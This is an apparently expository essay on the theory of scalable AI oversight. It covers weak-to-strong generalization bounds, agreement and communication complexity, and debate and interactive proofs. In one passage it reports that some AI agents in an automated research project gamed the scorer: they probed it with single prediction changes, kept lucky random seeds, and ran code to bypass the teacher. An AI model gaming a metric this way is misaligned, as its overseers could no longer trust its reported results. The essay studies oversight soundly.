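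The difference of 4 is the misfit, the mean squared difference that remains between the student's scores and the teacher's after training. One can picture each scoring rule as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their scores. The rules the student can express form a flat surface, and training finds the point on that surface nearest to the teacher. If the true rule also lies on the surface, then truth, student and teacher form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras' theorem

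teacher's error = student's error + misfit.

The theorem of Charikar and colleagues also covers students whose possible rules form any convex set, meaning that any blend of two rules in the set is also in the set. The angle at the student's corner can then be wider than a right angle, so the gain is at least the misfit. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the gain and the misfit were almost equal. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, where the misfit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

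A weak overseer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but it can use the misfit to tell how much its student has improved only if the student can express the true rule, or something close to it. For example, a student that can only give every hotel the same score will have a large misfit with a perfect teacher and will do far worse than that teacher.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, allow for this. Let A be the error the student would have even with correct labels, because it lacks a feature that matters. Then

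student's error = A + the part of the teacher's error that the student can express,

and the student beats its teacher only if the part it filters out is larger than A. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The hotel teacher gives the same totals if A is 2. A student with a feature for beaches but not for names has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. One with a feature for names but not for beaches has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its teacher's.

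The missing feature could be one the overseer really cares about. If a traveller sincerely dislikes hotels with long names, a student with no feature for name length discards that preference just as it would discard a mistake. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used carries a similar risk, since a student that favours its own predictions over the labels may override an unusual taste as if it were an error.

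A more capable student may also filter out fewer of its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably understand well how people behave, including the mistakes they make, whereas the students in their experiments may have had no features for imitating a small language model. A student that can easily predict what a person would say may learn to give that answer, even when it is wrong.

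*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for classification. The student's improvement over its teacher is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, so training for too long can remove the improvement.

### A limit in random-feature networks

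A student can beat its teacher even without pre-training. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights on the second. The student differs from the teacher only in having more units, so with enough training it could reproduce all the teacher's errors. Stopping training early prevents this. The student learns the broad patterns in the teacher's scores before the fine detail, and most of the teacher's errors are in the fine detail, which the teacher has too few units to capture.

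Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the student's gain over its teacher. They scale the target so that its mean square is 1, which gives a student that always answers zero an error of 1. If the teacher has learned as well as its size allows and has an error of L, the student's error is at least about L². For example, if the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's error can't be lower than about 0.01.

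The reason is geometric. A student that starts from zero and stops early has learned a fraction, between 0 and 1, of each pattern in the teacher's scores. It therefore always lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The ball has radius √(1 − L)/2, and the true rule lies at a distance of √(1 + 3L)/2 from its centre. The student can get no closer to the truth than the surface of the ball, so

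student's error ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))².

This is at least three quarters of L². If a student trained on correct labels would make no errors, the bound also limits how much of the gap the student can recover.

| Teacher's error | Student's error, at least | Gap recovered, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.99 |

The weakest teachers therefore leave the largest share of the gap open. The limit also holds for a chain of very wide students of this kind, because taking a fraction of a fraction still gives a point inside the ball. It does not apply to a student whose second layer has already learned something in pre-training, because that student does not start from zero.

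Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed when a student can reach the limit. They replaced the random errors of teacher and student with exact formulas. In these formulas, the student's error is never below L², and it comes within a constant factor of L² if the target has a single level of detail, the teacher has enough units to learn it, and training stops at the right time. The results assume universality, meaning that the features behave like normally distributed ones, so that the true errors approach the formulas as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. Oliveira and Paquette have not proved this, but their simulations match the formulas closely.

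Early stopping can fail to be enough when the target has two levels of detail. In one example, the target is mostly a coarse pattern, and a finer pattern makes up a share of about 1/d. The teacher has about d³ units, too few to learn the finer pattern, so its error is also about 1/d. However long the student trains, it can reduce that error only by a constant factor, because the teacher's output doesn't teach it the finer pattern.

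In another example, the teacher has about d⁵ units and learns both patterns, but by the time the student learns the finer one, it has also copied some of the teacher's errors on the coarse one. The teacher's error is then about 1/d³ and the student's lowest error is about 1/d⁵, while the square of the teacher's error would be about 1/d⁶. For d = 100, leaving out constant factors, the teacher's error is one in a million, the student's is one in ten billion, and the square is one in a trillion.

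Like early stopping, a penalty on large weights can hold a student back from copying its teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses this penalty and proves that the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as data and model size increase.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

An overseer may have several weak supervisors to choose from, such as a few small models or a panel of non-experts. A less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher, because the student may filter out its large error but inherit the smaller error of a more accurate one. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure.

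Li and Cai prove that a student cannot always work out which supervisor to trust by comparing the supervisors' answers on unlabelled cases, even if it has unlimited cases. In their example, each case has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 gives the score 2u + z + v and Supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v. The true score is either u/2 + v or −(u/2 + v).

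| Mean squared error | If the true score is u/2 + v | If it is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of Supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of Supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The student sees the same cases and the same supervisors' scores in both worlds. In the first world, training on Supervisor 1's scores makes the student worse and training on Supervisor 2's makes it better. The reverse is true in the second. The best mixture gives Supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. The student's error is 2 with the best mixture for its world and 3 with the best mixture for the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower average error without some knowledge of the true scores.

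Only one bit is missing here, and a single error-free label supplies it. If u and v are both +1, the true score is 1.5 in one world and −1.5 in the other. If the labels have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3, about 20 are enough to pick the right world 95% of the time.

The number of clean labels needed generally depends on the decision. (A clean label may contain random errors, but they must average out to zero.) To decide whether a student will beat its supervisor, the number grows as σ²/γ², where σ is the typical size of the errors in the clean labels and γ is the size of the student's gain or loss relative to the supervisor. Deciding this for many supervisors at once does not always require many more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 decisions when all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity. When each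 decision depended on a separate quantity, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

Choosing weights for m supervisors using n clean labels gives an expected excess error of at most v(m − 1)/n, where v is an upper limit on the mean square of the labels. With ten supervisors and v = 1, 900 labels bring the expected excess down to at most 0.01. This bound does not grow with the number of features the student has, which is why weak supervisors are most useful when clean labels are scarce.

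These results assume squared error and a student whose scores depend linearly on its labels, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data. The results are good news for an overseer that is weak because it is short of time, since it can judge a few hundred cases carefully and leave the rest to cheaper supervisors. An overseer that lacks the knowledge to judge the hard cases has no clean labels for them, and its systematic errors would not average out.

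### Drawing out what the student has learned

In the theory of Charikar and colleagues, pre-training fixes the student's features. Real fine-tuning also changes them, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a model that includes this change. The true reward is a sum of parts, one per task, and each part depends on the input through a single direction in a d-dimensional space. From pre-training, the student knows only that the direction for a given task lies within a smaller, s-dimensional subspace. The weak teacher knows one task well, and the student learns from the teacher's scores on inputs that come almost entirely from that subspace.

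Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction after about s^1.5 examples, up to logarithmic factors, while a learner without this head start needs at least about d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the student needs roughly 1,000 examples and the other learner needs at least about 10,000. The teacher thus selects and refines something the student had already partly learned. The teacher's errors still limit how precisely the student can find the direction.

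The student also keeps what it knew about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the correct reward makes it forget tasks that resemble the new one. However, the student with the weak teacher trains on inputs related to the task, while the one with correct rewards trains on inputs from the whole space. The choice of inputs may explain the difference in forgetting better than the teacher's weakness does.

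In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models need pre-training to outperform their teachers at all. They show that, for a class of hard concepts, a student that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the truth improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pre-training, from the Pythia and OLMo models. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their teachers, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later in pre-training. The proof that a random start fails is consistent with the results on random-feature networks because it assumes a number of examples proportional to the number of input dimensions, while those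 results assume unlimited training data.

If pre-training supplies most of the answer, the 2023 experiment may make the overseer's job look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues note that their student models were pre-trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well. A model that surpasses people would have no such examples of performance at its own level, so its knowledge may be harder to draw out with weak labels.

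### An automated search for better methods

In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

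One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, explicitly combines the two sources of information. It prompts the untrained student, in several wordings, to choose the better answer and uses the replies as a prior. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of case and calculates the probability that each label is correct, giving the student's prior more weight where the teacher seems unreliable. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the raw labels, and the method repeats the calculation with the improved student.

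Unlike a real overseer, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the gap recovered, which an automatic scorer calculated from the correct labels. Every score gave them information about the right answers. Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a coding task, one agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, so it needed neither the teacher nor the student. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even a search without cheating selects the methods that score best against the correct labels.

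Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

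Wen and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with the method that had recovered 0.78, using Anthropic's own training system. The score improved by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The model's preferences between answers before this training were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only to answer A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of what it knew.

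## Two-way conversation and the cost of agreement

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher labelled examples without knowing what the student was unsure about. A learner that can ask questions may need far less feedback. Suppose a traveller has 2²⁰ (about a million) either-or preferences about things like pillows and ferry seats. The planner has found two holidays that differ on only one of these preferences, but the traveller doesn't know which preference it is.

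If the traveller has to write instructions before the planner says anything, the instructions must cover every preference, which takes 1,048,576 bits. With fewer bits, two different lists of preferences would produce the same instructions, and the planner might need to know a preference on which they differ. Allowing one wrong choice in ten reduces the length only to about 557,000 bits, by the rate-distortion formula. If the planner speaks first, it can name the preference it needs in 20 bits, and the traveller can answer in one.

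Andrew Yao founded communication complexity in 1979. It studies how few bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on both their inputs. In a one-way protocol only one party sends bits, while in an interactive protocol they take turns. Interaction can reduce the number of bits exponentially, but no further, because a sender can replace any conversation of k bits with a single message that gives its reply at every point the conversation could reach, and there are fewer than 2ᵏ such points.

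Learning every preference would still take a million bits from the traveller, by the earlier counting argument. The planner can save bits by asking questions here because it knows which preference its decision depends on.

Communication complexity usually counts the bits sent by both sides, but bits are harder for a weak overseer to produce than for the learner. In the example, the total falls from about a million bits to 21, and the traveller's share falls to one. Counting only the overseer's bits can also mislead. For example, the planner could send the traveller every timetable and hotel description it has and ask for the number of the best plan. The reply would be short, but the traveller would have done all the planning.

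### How quickly two reasoners can agree

Two parties can also exchange opinions until they agree, instead of asking for particular facts. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior and follow the rules of probability cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson asked how long they would have to talk to reach agreement.

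Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a holiday will be a success. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each takes account of everything the other has said. Aaronson proved that they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For a difference of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, that is 2,000 messages. The number is the same whether each of them knows ten relevant facts or ten billion.

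The proof tracks the average square of their estimates. When Bob updates on Alice's estimate, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared difference between the two. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The average square can never exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) such increases can occur.

An exact estimate might have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson also gave a version with two-bit messages. Alice and Bob imagine a listener who hears the conversation but knows nothing else. Each says only whether their estimate is well above the listener's, well below it or close to it. The number of messages still doesn't depend on how much they know, but the proof's upper bound is 3,072/(δε²), or about 6 million messages in the example. Aaronson did not try to reduce that constant, and far fewer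 messages may be enough. The best lower bound he could prove for all protocols grows only as log(1/ε).

### Agreeing without sharing what they know

In ordinary communication complexity, two parties who each hold n random bits need to exchange about n bits to approximate a typical function of those bits. They can reach agreement with fewer bits because they can agree on a poor estimate.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give an example in which the answer depends on whether two random bits are the same. Suppose the traveller knows whether they want the coast or the mountains, and the planner knows which of the two a village offers. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the village will suit, so they agree before either has spoken, even though the planner would know the answer for certain after one bit from the traveller.

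Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy if the two sides' information overlaps, in the sense that at every stage of the conversation, what one side knows is worth less to someone who already knows what the other side knows. Two people who have read different reviews of the same hotel may come close to meeting this condition. An overseer who knows the goal and a learner that knows the facts are usually in the opposite position. A ferry timetable, for example, is worth more to someone who knows where the traveller wants to go. A learner's agreement with its overseer is therefore weak evidence that it has understood the goal.

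They can also share a false belief. If both wrongly think the ferries run all winter, they can agree on the island at once. Aaronson's guarantee uses probabilities from the common prior, so it doesn't show whether that prior is right.

Two agents can agree on an answer that is usually wrong, even when a short conversation would give them the right one. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each receive a random number and must name the sum, which wraps around to zero at a fixed limit. With a limit of 1,024, all 1,024 answers look equally likely to both agents. If a correct answer of zero scores slightly more than any other correct answer, both favour zero from the start and never change their minds. They are right once in 1,024 times, although telling each other their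 numbers would take only 20 bits.

Bedaywi and colleagues also show that a short conversation can exist but be hard to compute. Suppose two agents each receive a point in a network, and the points are either the same or directly linked. To find out which, the agents could agree in advance to colour the network so that linked points always have different colours. One agent then names its point's colour, and the other says whether its own point's colour matches. With four colours this takes three bits, but finding a colouring with few colours is NP-hard. In general, if the best conversation takes k bits, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect one of fewer than 2ᵏ⁻² bits, unless P = NP. For k = 12, that is 1,024 bits. However, an efficient algorithm can find a conversation that does nearly as well as the best one, with a length that depends on k and the accuracy required but not on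 how much each side knows.

### Verdicts and probabilities

Overseers often announce only what they would do, such as approve or reject, and leave out how sure they are. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how much this can lose. In their example, three hidden values b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. If the decision is whether to book a hotel, the probability that booking is right is

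0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1, so that the true probability is 0.45 and they should not book.

| Turn | If they announce probabilities | If they announce verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Book |
| Bob | 0.55 | Book |
| Alice | 0.45 | Book |

Alice can infer from Bob's 0.55 that b₂ is −1, and then work out the right answer. She would learn nothing from his verdict, because he would have said "book" whichever value he had seen. Further verdicts would only repeat the first one, which is wrong in a quarter of all cases.

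Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of language models different views of the same maze. When the models wrote down probabilities, they often did no better than when they exchanged only proposed moves, because the probabilities were biased. Calibrating the probabilities, so that, for example, things rated 70% likely happened 70% of the time, removed much of this problem and improved decisions for all the models tested. An overseer who adds "I'm 60% sure" to a verdict can therefore convey more than the verdict alone, provided the learner knows how often the overseer is right when 60% sure.

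Calibration can also replace Aumann's strongest assumptions, a common prior and perfect reasoning. The methods in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) reach agreement without either, using a reasonable amount of computation.

### Many agents and many objectives

An AI system may have to satisfy many people on many points. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends Aaronson's analysis to N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives. For every objective, any two agents' estimates must be within ε of each other with high probability. The agents can start from different priors. In the table, D is the number of possible situations for each objective, and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

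| Case | Cost, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method, for the hardest objectives | at least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that first build a common prior in small steps | at least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Agents with unlimited computing power | at most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| Agents with limited computing power | at most an amount of time exponential in D |

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead. The first bound, however, is mild for one overseer and one learner. With a thousand objectives and ε = 1%, it comes to about 27,000 bits if the constant factor is 1, or about 44 minutes of typing at 10 bits per second. The bound becomes a barrier only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous.

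The factor N² is also doubtful. The proof in the first version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), adds up the number of bits that two agents need over every pair, but one message can serve many pairs at once. For example, if 1,000 people each hold one number and all need to know the average, a coordinator can collect the numbers and send the average back to each person. This takes 2,000 messages, while there are about half a million pairs.

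The factor D can be much worse, because the number of situations doubles with every yes-or-no fact that describes them. It comes from trying to give all the agents the same prior. The lower bound that contains D covers only methods that try to do this, and an overseer and learner often don't need to. If the traveller and the planner disagree about how likely people are to enjoy camping, they don't have to settle this before the traveller says, "I want a hotel." The planner can accept the traveller's word about the traveller's own wishes.

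### An impossibly long calculation

Nayebi's analysis includes agents with limited computing power, which cannot calculate exact probabilities and so estimate them by drawing samples from one another's beliefs. For two such agents with a shared prior and a single objective, and with ε and δ both equal to 1/2, the formula gives about 10 to the power of 10^13.28 steps. That number has some 19 trillion digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the universe.

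This figure is an upper bound for one method, so agreement could take far less work. The task is trivial because, on a scale from 0 to 1, two agents who always answer 1/2 are within 1/2 of each other, and of anyone else, without exchanging any messages. Perfect reasoners who exchange their honest estimates need at most eight messages by Aaronson's formula. Almost all the work comes from a further requirement that an observer must find it hard to tell the limited agents from perfect reasoners. Aaronson introduced this requirement to rule out agents who ignore their evidence, and he described his own method of meeting it as impractical.

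Nayebi also proves a lower bound for limited agents that learn about each other's priors by sampling. If two priors differ only on a rare situation with probability ν, the agents need about 1/ν samples to notice. Nayebi takes this as a reason to expect that AI systems will always find some rare cases where they can score well without doing what people want. The bound is a problem when nobody knows where the rare cases are, but an overseer who knows of one can point to it directly, and naming one situation in a million takes only 20 bits. Nayebi likewise recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

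### Objectives with something in common

In the hardest case for Nayebi's first lower bound, the objectives are unrelated, so agreement on one does not help with the next. Many real objectives are related. If a thousand objectives follow from the same twenty weights in a reward function, the overseer only has to convey those twenty numbers, though it may have to give them more precisely.

The overseer can send even fewer bits when the learner already shares some of its objectives. Suppose the planner has the right value for 990 of the thousand objectives and announces all its values. The overseer needs about 78 bits to state which ten are wrong and another 66 to correct them to within 1%. That totals 144 bits, compared with about 6,600 to state every value. The overseer still has to check all thousand values, so the announcement reduces what it sends much more than it reduces its work.

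A small number of objectives can still be hard to convey. "Keep the patient healthy" counts as one objective in Nayebi's formula, but doctors need a great deal of information to judge whether a treatment meets it. Combining a hundred objectives into one reduces the communication needed only if the hundred follow from something simpler.

### When the two sides share no language

The discussion so far has assumed that each side understands the other's messages. Mistaken assumptions about the other side's prior make messages longer or ambiguous, and without a common language, extra bandwidth may be useless. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether a limited user, Bob, could get help from a powerful partner, Alice, without knowing her language.

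Bob wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no problem. Alice can solve it, and someone who knew her language could get the answer from her. Bob tries possible ways of interpreting Alice one by one. He uses each to ask for an answer and evidence he can check, and rejects any answer that fails the check.

Juba and Sudan prove that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs let a weak party check a powerful one's answers for exactly these problems. Outside this class, whatever strategy Bob uses, he will get wrong answers from some Alice who could help a user that understood her. What Bob can learn therefore depends on what he can check, even when Alice has unlimited power and wants to help.

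The search can be very slow. If the right interpretation of Alice takes k bits to describe, Bob may have to try about 2ᵏ interpretations, or roughly a million when k = 20. Juba and Sudan show that some exponential slowdown of this kind is unavoidable under a standard assumption about computation. Each failed attempt rules out little more than one interpretation, like a "no" to the question "Is it exactly goal number 17?"

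Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the idea to goals other than computing an answer. They call a user's ability to tell whether it is making progress "sensing." For example, a computer that does not know which format a printer expects can try one after another, as long as it can tell what comes out. They prove that if sensing is available, a universal strategy exists that eventually achieves the goal with any server that could help some user. Juba's later overview, *Compatibility among Diversity*, describes a form of sensing as inherently necessary for communicating with a sufficiently varied range of partners.

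The number of attempts needed depends heavily on how much the user can sense. A printer with ten two-way settings has 1,024 possible formats. If the user can tell only whether a page is right or wrong, finding the right format may take 1,024 pages. If the user can tell from the first page which settings are wrong, the second page can be right.

The overseer corresponds to the user and the learner to the server. In the earlier example, the planner could not learn from more nods whether a nod meant yes or no. But if the traveller nods at a picture of the coast and sees the planner book the mountains, the traveller can shake their head next time. The traveller only needs to recognise the wrong booking, and the two never have to discuss what a nod means.

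This remedy works only if the overseer can recognise success and tolerate early mistakes, and a weak overseer may be unable to do either. A traveller who does not know that the ferries stop in October will approve a plan that strands them, and will conclude that the planner understood. Goldreich and colleagues count a goal as achieved if only a finite number of attempts in an endless series fail. That standard is reasonable for printing pages, but not for surgery, where a patient may not survive the early mistakes that would show whether the surgeon has understood which risks are worth taking.

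## Proofs and debates that a limited judge can check

A traveller who does not know that the ferries stop in October can still reject a plan that would strand them if a rival planner points to the last sailing in the timetable. The traveller's verdict still carries at most one bit, but it is now about a question they could not have settled alone.

A planner that can read timetables learns nothing about ferries from this verdict, but the traveller can act on it, and whoever trains the planners can reward the one that was right. Debate therefore lets a weak overseer give correct answers to harder questions without increasing how much information the overseer can convey to the learner. Complexity theory gives a way to measure how much harder those questions can be.

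### Sorting problems by difficulty

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. They call the amount of a resource polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time |
| NP | Every yes answer has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time |
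| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXPTIME | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
| NEXP | Every yes answer has a proof of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time |

Each class contains all the ones above it. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the NP problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a much faster method than trying every group, but anyone given 300 names can check all 44,850 pairs. A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A yes answer seems to have no short proof, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. Most researchers believe that these classes contain problems outside P, but whether P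 and NP differ was still an open question on 3 December 2026.

### One prover and a judge who tosses coins

In an interactive proof, a judge limited to polynomial time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Suppose the prover claims that two wines taste different, but the judge cannot tell them apart. The judge secretly pours one of them at random and asks which it is. If the wines taste the same, the prover can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

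A judge can use chance in a similar way to check enormous calculations. Suppose the prover claims to know the total of a formula over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting 100 yes-or-no variables. The judge has the formula as a polynomial of degree at most 10 in each variable and does all arithmetic modulo a prime near a billion.

The prover starts with the first variable and sends a polynomial in that variable alone, which should give the total over the other 99. The judge checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The judge then replaces the variable with a random number, and the prover has to justify the polynomial's value there in the same way. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the judge calculates the formula once, at the chosen random numbers.

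A prover that starts with a false total must send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so the random number usually exposes the lie and otherwise passes it on to the next round. The chance that a lie survives all 100 rounds is at most 100 × 10 in a billion, or one in a million.

Shamir extended this method in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. A judge with polynomial time can therefore check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Problems outside PSPACE don't have interactive proofs, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy by trying every possible conversation in turn.

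For NP problems, the PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a prover can encode a solution so that a judge who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fair chance of noticing if it is wrong. Repeating the check makes the judge less likely to miss an error.

These methods do not carry over to questions about what a person wants. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that both theorems become false when the computation can consult a black box, which answers questions but has no known formula. Human judgement is such a black box. A traveller can say whether they would take a room with a balcony (1) or without one (0), but the judge's last step in the calculation above might require the traveller's opinion of a room where "balcony" equals 417,332.

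### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They showed that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues sketch an argument for this result that needs no algebra in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

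Suppose Alice claims that a computation ends in "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, using 1,000 bits of memory. She writes down what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation does not lead where she says it does, and Bob points to that half. Alice then writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and they repeat this until, after 100 rounds, they reach a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is true, every half Bob could pick is also correct, so she wins. In total, Alice writes about 100,000 bits and Bob writes 100.

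The idea of debate before a limited judge is older than its use in AI safety. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, trace it to alternating computation, a standard model of games in which each player sees all the other's moves. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano extended debate to all problems in NEXP by adding cross-examination, in which one debater questions particular steps of the other's argument.

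In its 2018 form, debate covers exactly the same class of problems as a single prover, but it gives the judge a simpler task. Bob's objection replaces the random tests, so the judge only has to check one ordinary step. That step can also be a question that a person answers, such as whether a traveller would accept a particular room.

### Judges who read or remember very little

Demirci and Say (2012) report in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* that Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of a debate, however long it is. The judge runs in polynomial time and needs only logarithmically many coin tosses, about as many as it takes to choose a place to look. Choosing one position in a debate of a million bits takes 20 tosses. In return, the judge has to accept a small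 chance of error.

The count does not include the input. In a debate about a long contract, the judge may still have to read the whole contract, which an overseer short of time cannot do.

The judge's memory may also be limited, and with a single prover, a shorter proof can require more of it. Suppose the judge can read a million-bit document only once and later needs to know one bit of it. The judge can divide the document into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits and store a short random fingerprint of each. The prover then repeats the block containing that bit, and the judge checks its fingerprint against the stored one. To cut the proof to 100 bits, the judge would have to use 100-bit blocks and store 10,000 fingerprints.

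A second debater can help a judge whose memory is fixed, however long the input. Demirci and Say describe a debate about a machine with a fixed number of pointers moving over the input. The prover announces what every pointer sees, while the judge secretly picks one pointer and follows only that one. With eight pointers, the judge catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/8 in each run, so a prover that lies in 24 runs escapes about 4% of the time. (This version lets a dishonest prover keep the judge waiting for ever, which counts as a failure to prove the claim.)

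The judge can settle still harder problems if the opposing debater, the refuter, can hide messages from the prover.

| What the prover sees of the refuter's messages | Problems a fixed-memory judge can settle without coins | With a fixed number of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Those a fixed-memory machine could solve alone | P |
| Nothing | Those solvable with memory proportional to the input, if the machine may guess | PSPACE |
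| Some of them | Those solvable in time 2 to a multiple of the input's length | EXPTIME |

A prover that can't see an objection can't tailor its later lies to it. Demirci and colleagues also show that a judge with fixed memory can settle every problem in P in polynomial time when the refuter hides some messages from the prover and the judge can toss more coins. When they wrote, nobody knew whether such a judge could do the same with a single prover's written proof, even in exponential time.

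### Counting every bit the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* also counts the bits of the input that the judge reads. Alice argues that the answer is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1. Both see the whole input and have unlimited computing power. They take turns adding bits to a transcript, and then the judge makes queries, each of which reveals one bit of the input or the transcript. The judge can choose each query based on the answers to earlier ones but cannot use randomness. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of queries the judge needs to ensure that the debater who is right can always win.

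To get a first upper bound, we can write the problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. For example, a holiday is possible if either the ferry or the flight is running and either the hotel or the campsite is open. The circuit for this has two OR gates feeding one AND gate.

Alice, who argues that the holiday is impossible, has to point to an OR gate that she says gives 0. Bob then has to point to an input of that gate that he says is 1. The judge reads both choices and looks up that input. If the hotel and campsite are both closed, Alice points to the gate that takes them as inputs, and Bob loses whichever he picks. If a ferry is running and the campsite is open, Bob can point to an input that is 1 whichever gate Alice picks.

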